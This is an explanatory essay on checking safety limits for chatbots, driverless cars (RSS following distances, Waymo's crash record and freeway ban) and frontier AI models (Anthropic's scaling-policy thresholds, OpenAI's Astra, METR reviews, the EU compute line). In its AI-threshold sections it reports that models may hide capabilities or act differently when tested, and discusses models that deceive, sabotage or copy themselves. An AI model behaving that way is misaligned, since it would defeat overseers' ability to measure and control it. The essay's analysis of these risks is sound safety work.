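Suppose a chatbot meets a limit of 1% on answers with a cost above 0, and the cost model is wrong about 14% of its answers. Up to 15% of the answers could then be harmful. Testing the chatbot on more prompts wouldn't reduce this figure, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the share of answers with a cost above 0. The 14% may also be too low, since training rewards low costs and can favour harmful answers that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless.

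Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train their chatbots and to calculate the safe shares of 96.1% and 91.5%. When GPT-4 judged answers to mostly different prompts, the shares were 72.0% and 68.6%. GPT-4 had also rated the untrained chatbots as less safe than the cost model did, so training doesn't explain the whole gap. Dai and colleagues' reduction to 2.45% is stronger evidence because people labelled the answers. The researchers also collected new labels in every round, so the cost model learned from the chatbot's latest answers.

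If people label the filter's calibration data, conformal risk control's guarantee about misses holds even when the scoring model is poor, but the filter then has to block more harmless answers. If another model supplies the labels, that model's mistakes directly affect the guarantee.

### When prompts change

These statistical guarantees assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test or calibration data. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after release and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Bista and colleagues note that, as with the monitor, the size of such a shift adds to the error rate, so a shift of 3 percentage points can raise a 1% limit on false alarms to 4%.

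*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) measures such failures in language models that send instructions to other software. After the attacks changed form, a filter with a fixed cutoff exceeded its permitted violation rate, with violations of 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. A method that set separate cutoffs for different fields of an instruction, and recalibrated them on the new attacks, kept violations to at most 0.06%. But recalibration needs labelled examples of the new attacks, so it can't protect the system when those attacks first appear.

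Separate limits also worked more reliably on unfamiliar tools. With a permitted rate of 2%, the method with a cutoff for each field stayed within its limit in all 24 tests, while a method with a limit on the total did so in 12.

Averages over prompts are especially misleading when someone is attacking the chatbot. If it gives harmful answers to 2.45% of test prompts, an attacker who finds one of those prompts and keeps using it may get a harmful answer every time. A filter that misses 1% of harmful answers will probably let at least one through in 100 independent attempts. A limit on every prompt would rule out both, but rectified training applies the limit only to the prompts in its training data. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues had researchers search for prompts that produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training data. This protects the chatbot against the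 attacks they found and perhaps similar ones, but it doesn't guarantee anything about other attacks.

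## A following distance and a crash rate for driverless cars

Requirements for driverless cars can directly limit quantities that anyone can measure, such as the distance between two cars or the number of crashes, whereas people often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. One requirement is a threshold, the minimum distance a car must keep from the car ahead, which a runtime monitor can check many times a second. Another is a bound on crashes per mile, which takes millions of miles to check. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, has an excellent crash record, but California banned its cars from freeways in November 2026 because they kept driving into construction zones.

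### Calculating the distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the minimum following distance as part of **Responsibility-Sensitive Safety** (RSS). RSS is a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye that turns five common-sense driving rules into formulas. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind.

The formula assumes the worst reasonable case. The car ahead suddenly brakes at a rate B. The car behind needs ρ seconds to respond and may be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. If the rear car drives at speed v and the front car at speed w, the minimum distance is

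d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response takes 1 second, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

- vρ is how far the rear car travels during the response at its current speed, which is 30 m.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance from accelerating, 1.5 m.
- (v + aρ)²/(2b) is the rear car's braking distance. It is now driving at 33 m/s. Braking from 33 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 8.25 seconds at an average speed of 16.5 m/s, which makes 136.1 m.
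- w²/(2B) is the front car's braking distance, 56.3 m. It counts in the rear car's favour because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

The total is about 111 m. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so once the front car is slower it stays slower, and the gap is smallest when both have stopped.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

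| Assumptions at 30 m/s | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 111 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 66 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 seconds | 83 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate during the response | 86 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 123 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 168 m |

The rear car's maker can test that car's brakes and response time, but the rear car can't measure how hard the car ahead can brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the 8 used in the formula, it stops in 11 m less. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 34 km/h. If the rear car wasn't accelerating, it still stops with 14 m to spare.

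### What the rule guarantees

When a car gets closer than d, RSS defines the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". The rear car breaks the rule only if it fails to respond this way. For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not start moving.

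Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. When the gap first becomes too short, it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with the cars at a safe distance or the rear car at a standstill, and the same argument then applies to the next dangerous situation. Unlike the safe set of a barrier function, the set of safe distances isn't forward invariant, because the gap may fall below the safe distance for a while. The threshold it always stays above is zero.

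*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for driving along a lane. The paper also derives monitors from the checked model to measure how closely simulated cars follow that model.

The argument for the rear car fails when another driver cuts in, because the gap can suddenly become far too short. Suppose a car moves in 40 m ahead at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s². A rear car that responds after 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s² will hit it. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the rear car with 10 m to spare, and RSS requires this harder braking if it doesn't cause another accident. If the car had moved in only 25 m ahead, even braking at 8 m/s² wouldn't prevent a crash, and RSS would hold the driver who cut in responsible.

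The guarantee is therefore that the car won't *cause* a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a freeway can't prevent them from hitting it, and could avoid such situations only by staying parked. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no single car can ensure absolute safety. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

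### Traffic flow and sensors

One objection is that such long gaps would block traffic. With 5 m cars and gaps of 111 m, a lane moving at 30 m/s carries about 930 cars an hour, while a busy freeway lane can carry around 2,000. If every car had to assume that the one ahead might stop instantly, the lane would carry only about 630 an hour.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a higher B makes the guarantee more reliable and the driving more timid. They want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. They also note that a driverless car usually responds faster and brakes better than a human driver. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the minimum distance falls to 42 m and the lane carries about 2,300 cars an hour. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to systems that assist human drivers, also requires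 that the rules allow agile driving.

This answer works well on a dry road. On ice, no car can brake at 6 m/s², so the car has to leave more distance or slow down. Hard braking also demands more of the driver behind, who may be following too closely. Under RSS, the front car isn't responsible for that gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, but that rule could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead.

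Sensor errors are a more serious problem, because the proof covers only decisions based on correct measurements. If the rear car overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the calculated distance is 3.8 m too short. If it doesn't detect the front car, it can't calculate a distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites an extension called PURSS that accounts for uncertain perception.

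Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own reply is to have at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They aim for at most one death per billion hours of driving and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to check the sensors. The arithmetic is plausible. If each subsystem makes a dangerous mistake once in 30,000 hours, and the mistakes are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Confirming the rate for each subsystem separately takes about 90,000 hours without a dangerous mistake.

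This argument depends on the two subsystems failing independently. If a condition such as thick fog makes both fail together once in a million hours, the combined failure rate is about a thousand times the target, and 100,000 hours of recordings would probably not reveal the problem.

### How many miles a crash rate needs

A limit on crashes per mile covers every cause of a crash, including bad sensors and wrong assumptions about other drivers. Checking whether cars meet the limit requires counting crashes.

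The rule of three applies to miles as it did to the warehouse robot's shifts. If p is the chance of a crash in any mile, the chance of n independent miles without a crash is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5% when np is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n miles without a crash give a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to deaths on American roads. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes

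3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Most cars that meet the limit would still fail this test:

| True death rate | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Twice the limit | 0.25% |
| Equal to the limit | 5% |
| Half the limit | 22% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% |
| 1/58 of the limit | 95% |

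A developer who wants a 95% chance of passing the test needs a car whose crash rate is at most 1/58 of the limit. The test rarely passes a car that is too dangerous, but it rejects many that are safe enough.

Allowing some deaths makes the test fairer but longer. With one death allowed, it takes about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if driverless cars really had a 20% lower death rate than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries takes only 161 million miles. The human death rate changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car that matched human drivers then would have had a death rate well above theirs in 2013.

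Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue for RSS. Their target is one death per billion hours, or one per 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Driving 30 billion miles without a death would not show with 95% confidence that a car meets this target, because a car exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 90 billion miles without a death.

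### When the software changes

A crash count applies only to the version of the software that drove the miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that changing a single line of the planning software means driving the miles again, because the change may have introduced a new failure. Replaying recorded drives can't rule that out, since other drivers would have reacted differently to the new behaviour. A simulator can't either, because it may predict one version's crash rate well and still miss an odd manoeuvre that only the next version makes.

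Restarting the mile count after every change is too strict if most changes are minor. But combining miles from different versions assumes the new version is no worse than the old ones, which the count can't show. Waymo combines all its driverless miles and says that splitting them would leave too few for reliable comparisons. It evaluates each new release separately before using it.

If 20 software versions had each driven an equal share of Waymo's 271 million miles, each would have driven about 13.6 million. Even with no deaths, a version's record would show only that its death rate was below 22 per 100 million miles, which is 20 times the human rate from 2013. Injury crashes are common enough to judge each version. At Waymo's average rate, a version would have about 9, compared with 51 for human drivers over the same distance.

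If a version is soon replaced, even injury crash totals may not show that it was less safe than earlier ones. If the newest version were only as safe as a human driver and drove 2 million miles, it would add about 6 injury crashes to Waymo's total of roughly 183.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 in the same places. The difference is 82%, or 841 fewer crashes. About 3 crashes caused serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected with human drivers. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

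With about 183 injury crashes, chance could move Waymo's rate by around 15% either way, which is far too little to explain the gap with human drivers. The human benchmark is less certain, because Waymo raises it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a similar difference over about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. In Austin, their crash rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

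The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and it doesn't meet their condition that nobody dies. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit and killed by another car. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

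Waymo's figures also show that a following distance would prevent little on its own. In 88 of its injury crashes, nearly half, one vehicle ran into the back of another. The number of these crashes is only 48% below the human benchmark, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Some of the 88 are crashes in which the Waymo was hit from behind, which it can't prevent by keeping its distance from the car ahead.

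### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

In 2026, Waymo's cars broke the rule to stay out of closed lanes, which is also a threshold. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones on freeways.

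After the fix, three Waymo cars still drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives these dates and reports Waymo's statement that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

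The ban doesn't contradict the crash record, because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash count. Even if 20 entries into closed lanes had each caused an injury crash, Waymo's total would have risen only from about 183 injury crashes to 203, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 80%. As with a robot's cost budget, many uneventful cases can outweigh a few very bad ones in an average. Here the people at risk are construction workers, who gain little from safer driving elsewhere in the city.

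Waymo also compares itself with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, acknowledged before the freeway launch that "the edge cases are different" there. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues more broadly that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations and minor incidents.

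A regulator that looked only at the average would have had no reason to act, while one that demanded perfect compliance everywhere might have stopped a service that prevents many injuries. California's ban avoids both problems because it applies only to freeways, so Waymo's cars can still drive on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strong. The ban has a downside if some passengers switch to human drivers, but nobody can calculate how large it is without knowing how Waymo's crash rate on freeways compares with theirs.

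The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before it lifts the ban. The number of closures the cars meet and the number they enter are better measures of this than miles driven, because most freeway miles contain no closure. By the rule of three, 300 closures without an entry would support an upper limit of 1% on the chance of entering a closure, if the closures were varied enough to count as independent. A fleet that met ten closures a day could drive into about three a month and still be within that limit.

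## Capability thresholds at AI companies

A regulator can count car crashes and compare the total with a limit. Nobody wants to check a limit on catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, by counting them. Companies that build the most capable AI models therefore limit something they can test for in advance. They name a level of dangerous ability, called a **capability threshold**, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it:

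*Every model is below the threshold or has the stronger safeguards.*

Under a capability-threshold policy, a model may reach the threshold as long as the required safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

### From risk to a test score

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company to keeping catastrophic risk below "acceptable levels", but gives no figure comparable to Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours of driving. It uses capability thresholds instead. One threshold is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company estimates this ability from tests, so the test score is a proxy for a capability,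 which is itself a proxy for risk.

The same capability can carry very different risks, depending on who can use the model and what they could do without it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company had its first Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026, but offered them only to selected partners until stronger safeguards were ready in June. General release of the same models would have been riskier in February than in June. A model may also be dangerous in a way that no threshold describes.

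Tests can underestimate a capability because a model often does better with good prompts, extra tools or further training. Version 2.2 therefore requires testing the model without its safety training and with the resources a realistic attacker would have. Such tests are hard to do well. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Models may also hide what they can do or behave differently when they notice a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both possibilities among its limitations.

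What a test result shows also depends on how hard the test is. A model that fails an easy test, such as answering textbook questions about viruses, probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but passing doesn't show that it can. Passing a very hard test is strong evidence of danger, while failing one proves little. A model that passes every easy test but hasn't yet passed a hard one could be on either side of the threshold, so the answer is "unknown", as it can be with an incomplete verifier.

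The warehouse robot's owner could add up the sensor's errors and set a margin to cover them, but nobody has a reliable figure for the errors in measuring an AI model's capabilities.

### A margin measured in effective compute

Anthropic's first policy set a numerical margin measured in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computation and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

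The 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. The tests also had to include a sixfold buffer, so that they would flag a model while it was still a factor of six below the threshold. Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The tests then have to flag any model with 100 units or more. A model with 99 units passes, but it must be tested again by 396 units, which is still below 600. Without the buffer, a model could pass at 599 units and grow to almost 2,400 before its next test.

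| Policy | When Anthropic tests or reports again | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | after 4× effective compute or 3 months | 6× effective compute |
| Versions 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | after 4× effective compute or 6 months of other improvements | "sufficiently" far below, as judged by the company |
| Versions 3.0 to 3.4, from February 2026 | risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable release | no figure |

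The buffer worked only if Anthropic could predict how a capability grows with effective compute. In 2024 the company acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't support confident predictions about it. One round of tests had also finished three days late. Version 2.0 of its policy dropped the sixfold figure and required informal forecasts instead.

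This was more honest than keeping a number that nobody could verify, but it weakened the protection against growth between tests. Under version 2.2, the officer in charge of the policy is allowed but not required to limit further training of a model just below the threshold to less than a fourfold increase. The longer interval also weakens protection, because better prompts and tools can make an existing model more dangerous without any new training. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no other way to do so.

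### Waiting for proof or ruling out danger

When the tests leave doubt, a company can follow one of two rules:

- *Wait for proof.* Add safeguards only when the tests show that the model has reached the threshold.
- *Cannot rule out.* Add safeguards unless the tests show that the model has not reached it.

Suppose a test scores a dangerous ability from 0 to 100, the threshold is 60, and a score can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction. Only a score of 70 or more proves that the model has reached the threshold, and only a score below 50 proves that it hasn't. If all errors within this range are equally likely, the rules make these mistakes:

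| True ability | Wait for proof (act at 70) | Cannot rule out (act at 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 58, just below | none | adds unnecessary safeguards 90% of the time |
| 62, just above | omits necessary safeguards 90% of the time | none |

The cannot-rule-out rule is a form of tightening, like the warehouse robot's 1.2 m rule. It enforces a limit of 50 on the score to protect a limit of 60 on the ability. The margin grows when the tests are less accurate. If the possible error rises from 10 points to 30, the company has to act at a score of 30, while a company that waits for proof would not act until the score reached 90.

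A company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards therefore has a reason to improve its tests if it must rule out danger, but it benefits from poor tests if it may wait for proof of danger. Even the stricter rule fails if the company underestimates the error in its tests. If it believes that scores are accurate to within 5 points, it adds extra safeguards only at a score of 55 or higher, so a model with a true ability of 62 and a score of 52 gets none.

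### Safeguards before proof

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy follows the cannot-rule-out rule. If the company can't show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it must act as though the model had passed it. The next set of safeguards at the time, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), requires defences against persistent attempts to misuse the model and against its theft by criminals and most other attackers, though not by state programs that target Anthropic specifically.

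Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having shown that any model had passed the weapons threshold. In its explanation of version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes such decisions as precautionary and says that it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost. The safeguards also burden users. Amodei acknowledges that filters strict enough to miss very few dangerous biology requests also block many harmless ones, and that competitors advertise their more permissive models to biologists.

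OpenAI used the same rule for hacking in August 2026. Its framework rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the unreleased model Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out this level. The company had not yet classified Astra as Critical, but it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, tightened security around its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and paused any work with it that didn't meet the new rules.

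In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published stronger evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. If OpenAI had waited for this result before tightening security, Astra would have spent at least three more months under the old rules.

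The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, so success in this hard test is meaningful evidence of hacking ability. But the test doesn't show that the models could break into any well-run company, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this network. So a rule to act once a model succeeds in, say, 20% of runs would have given no warning before GPT-6 Astra, even though 20% sounds like a generous margin.

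### What version 3 replaced

Under version 2.2, if a model reached a threshold and Anthropic couldn't provide the necessary safeguards or an equivalent temporary measure, the company had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause training models with similar or greater capabilities until the security standard was in place.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this division. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter, and says developers should make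 a strong argument that even well-funded attackers wouldn't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic states that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason is that governments have been slow to act on AI safety. The third is that one company alone may be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cites a report from the research institute RAND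 that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Ambiguity alone is a weak reason to give up the cannot-rule-out rule, which exists for ambiguous cases and had worked in May 2025. Ambiguity does make it harder to persuade others, because "we can't rule out that this is dangerous" is a weaker argument for regulation than "this is dangerous". A stronger reason is that, if the required safeguards are impossible, the rule means stopping whenever doubt remains. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

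Critics reply that this takes away most of what made the policy a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new version a plan of action and argues that the change broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. thezvi also notes that Anthropic describes its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep risks low, so by the company's own account, doing less isn't enough. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticises Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

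Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, but it has reversed the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason to add safeguards, whereas doubt about competitors releases Anthropic from version 3's commitment to delay. If there is *clear evidence* that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is *strong evidence* that all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, it will delay to match those measures. The company says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

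### Thresholds that move

A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, it turned this threshold into a checkpoint because it no longer thought the ability, at the level first described, called for ASL-3 safeguards. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer automatically have to apply them. Anthropic also changed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, so that the standard no longer required protection against employees with access to the model's weights. It argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from tricking the model than from stealing it.

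The threshold for AI research has changed the most. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a lower threshold, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3 took effect two weeks later, and its current text does not include the lower threshold. A separate threshold, for models that might sabotage the company's work, covers part of the same danger.

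A model now reaches the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

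In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed this definition. The threshold is no longer met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it equally, leaving the overall rate of progress constant. The company said that it wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and that this had proved difficult to define.

Each revision has a plausible reason, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes. But the promise holds only until the next version of the policy, and the company is most likely to find problems with a threshold when its models are close to reaching it.

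### An estimate of 1.9 and a limit of 2

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was close to the doubling threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to much of the company's internal data. Its main result, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

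The interval includes 2, so the two decision rules lead to different choices. A company that waits for proof of a doubling wouldn't act, because the true figure could be 1.5, but a company that has to rule out a doubling would act, because the figure could be 2.8. If the interval kept the same proportions, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 to prove a doubling and be below about 1.4 to rule one out.

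Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the situation as of 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. A model can therefore be at the threshold while the risk is still low, as it should be if the threshold is to give early warning.

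On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner explains that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only a single model.

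Acting on expectations gives a company a margin of time, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

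Meeting the threshold also has milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy. Version 2.2 required, at a minimum, protection against theft by states once AI dramatically accelerated progress. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. None of these plans requires a pause. The milder consequences may have made it easier for the company to announce that it had met the threshold, but they also give the public less protection.

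### When the argument depends on weakness

In October 2026, METR published a separate review of the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions and cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as fairly lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

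METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on their training or the safeguards around them. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

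This matters for thresholds because the argument that models are too weak to be dangerous stops holding as they improve. Under Version 3.4, that argument is enough at first, but once the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company must show more, for example that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. If it can't show that by then, a low risk rating for today's models is little reason to expect the next ones to be low risk.

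### A limit on perplexity

Pass-or-fail tests of dangerous abilities often give little warning, so OpenAI has proposed a measure that changes gradually. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

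A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the words that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

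A developer can calculate perplexity precisely and with little compute on a fixed set of texts, which nearly removes the measurement error that makes other capability thresholds so hard to apply. The developer can also calculate it during training and stop before the model reaches the limit. But like training compute in European law, perplexity is a distant proxy for danger, because good text prediction doesn't show whether a model can attack a computer network.

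Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argues that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

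A developer could game the measure simply by making the model less confident. Suppose the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. If the developer spreads the probabilities more evenly, so that the correct word gets 0.4, perplexity rises to 2.5. The model still ranks the words in the same order, so it can choose the same ones and is just as capable. An agreement would therefore have to specify which version of the model a company measures and let someone outside the company check it.

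## A compute line and a safety margin in European rules

Companies choose their own capability thresholds and can revise them, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets one threshold for all of them, based on the computation used in training. If a general-purpose AI model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication), the Act presumes that it poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

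A model may cross the compute line, just as it may reach a company's own capability threshold, but crossing it without taking these precautions violates the Act. The Act gives no figure for the risk that may remain after they are taken. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 addresses that remaining risk with a safety margin, whose size each company decides.

### What counts as training compute

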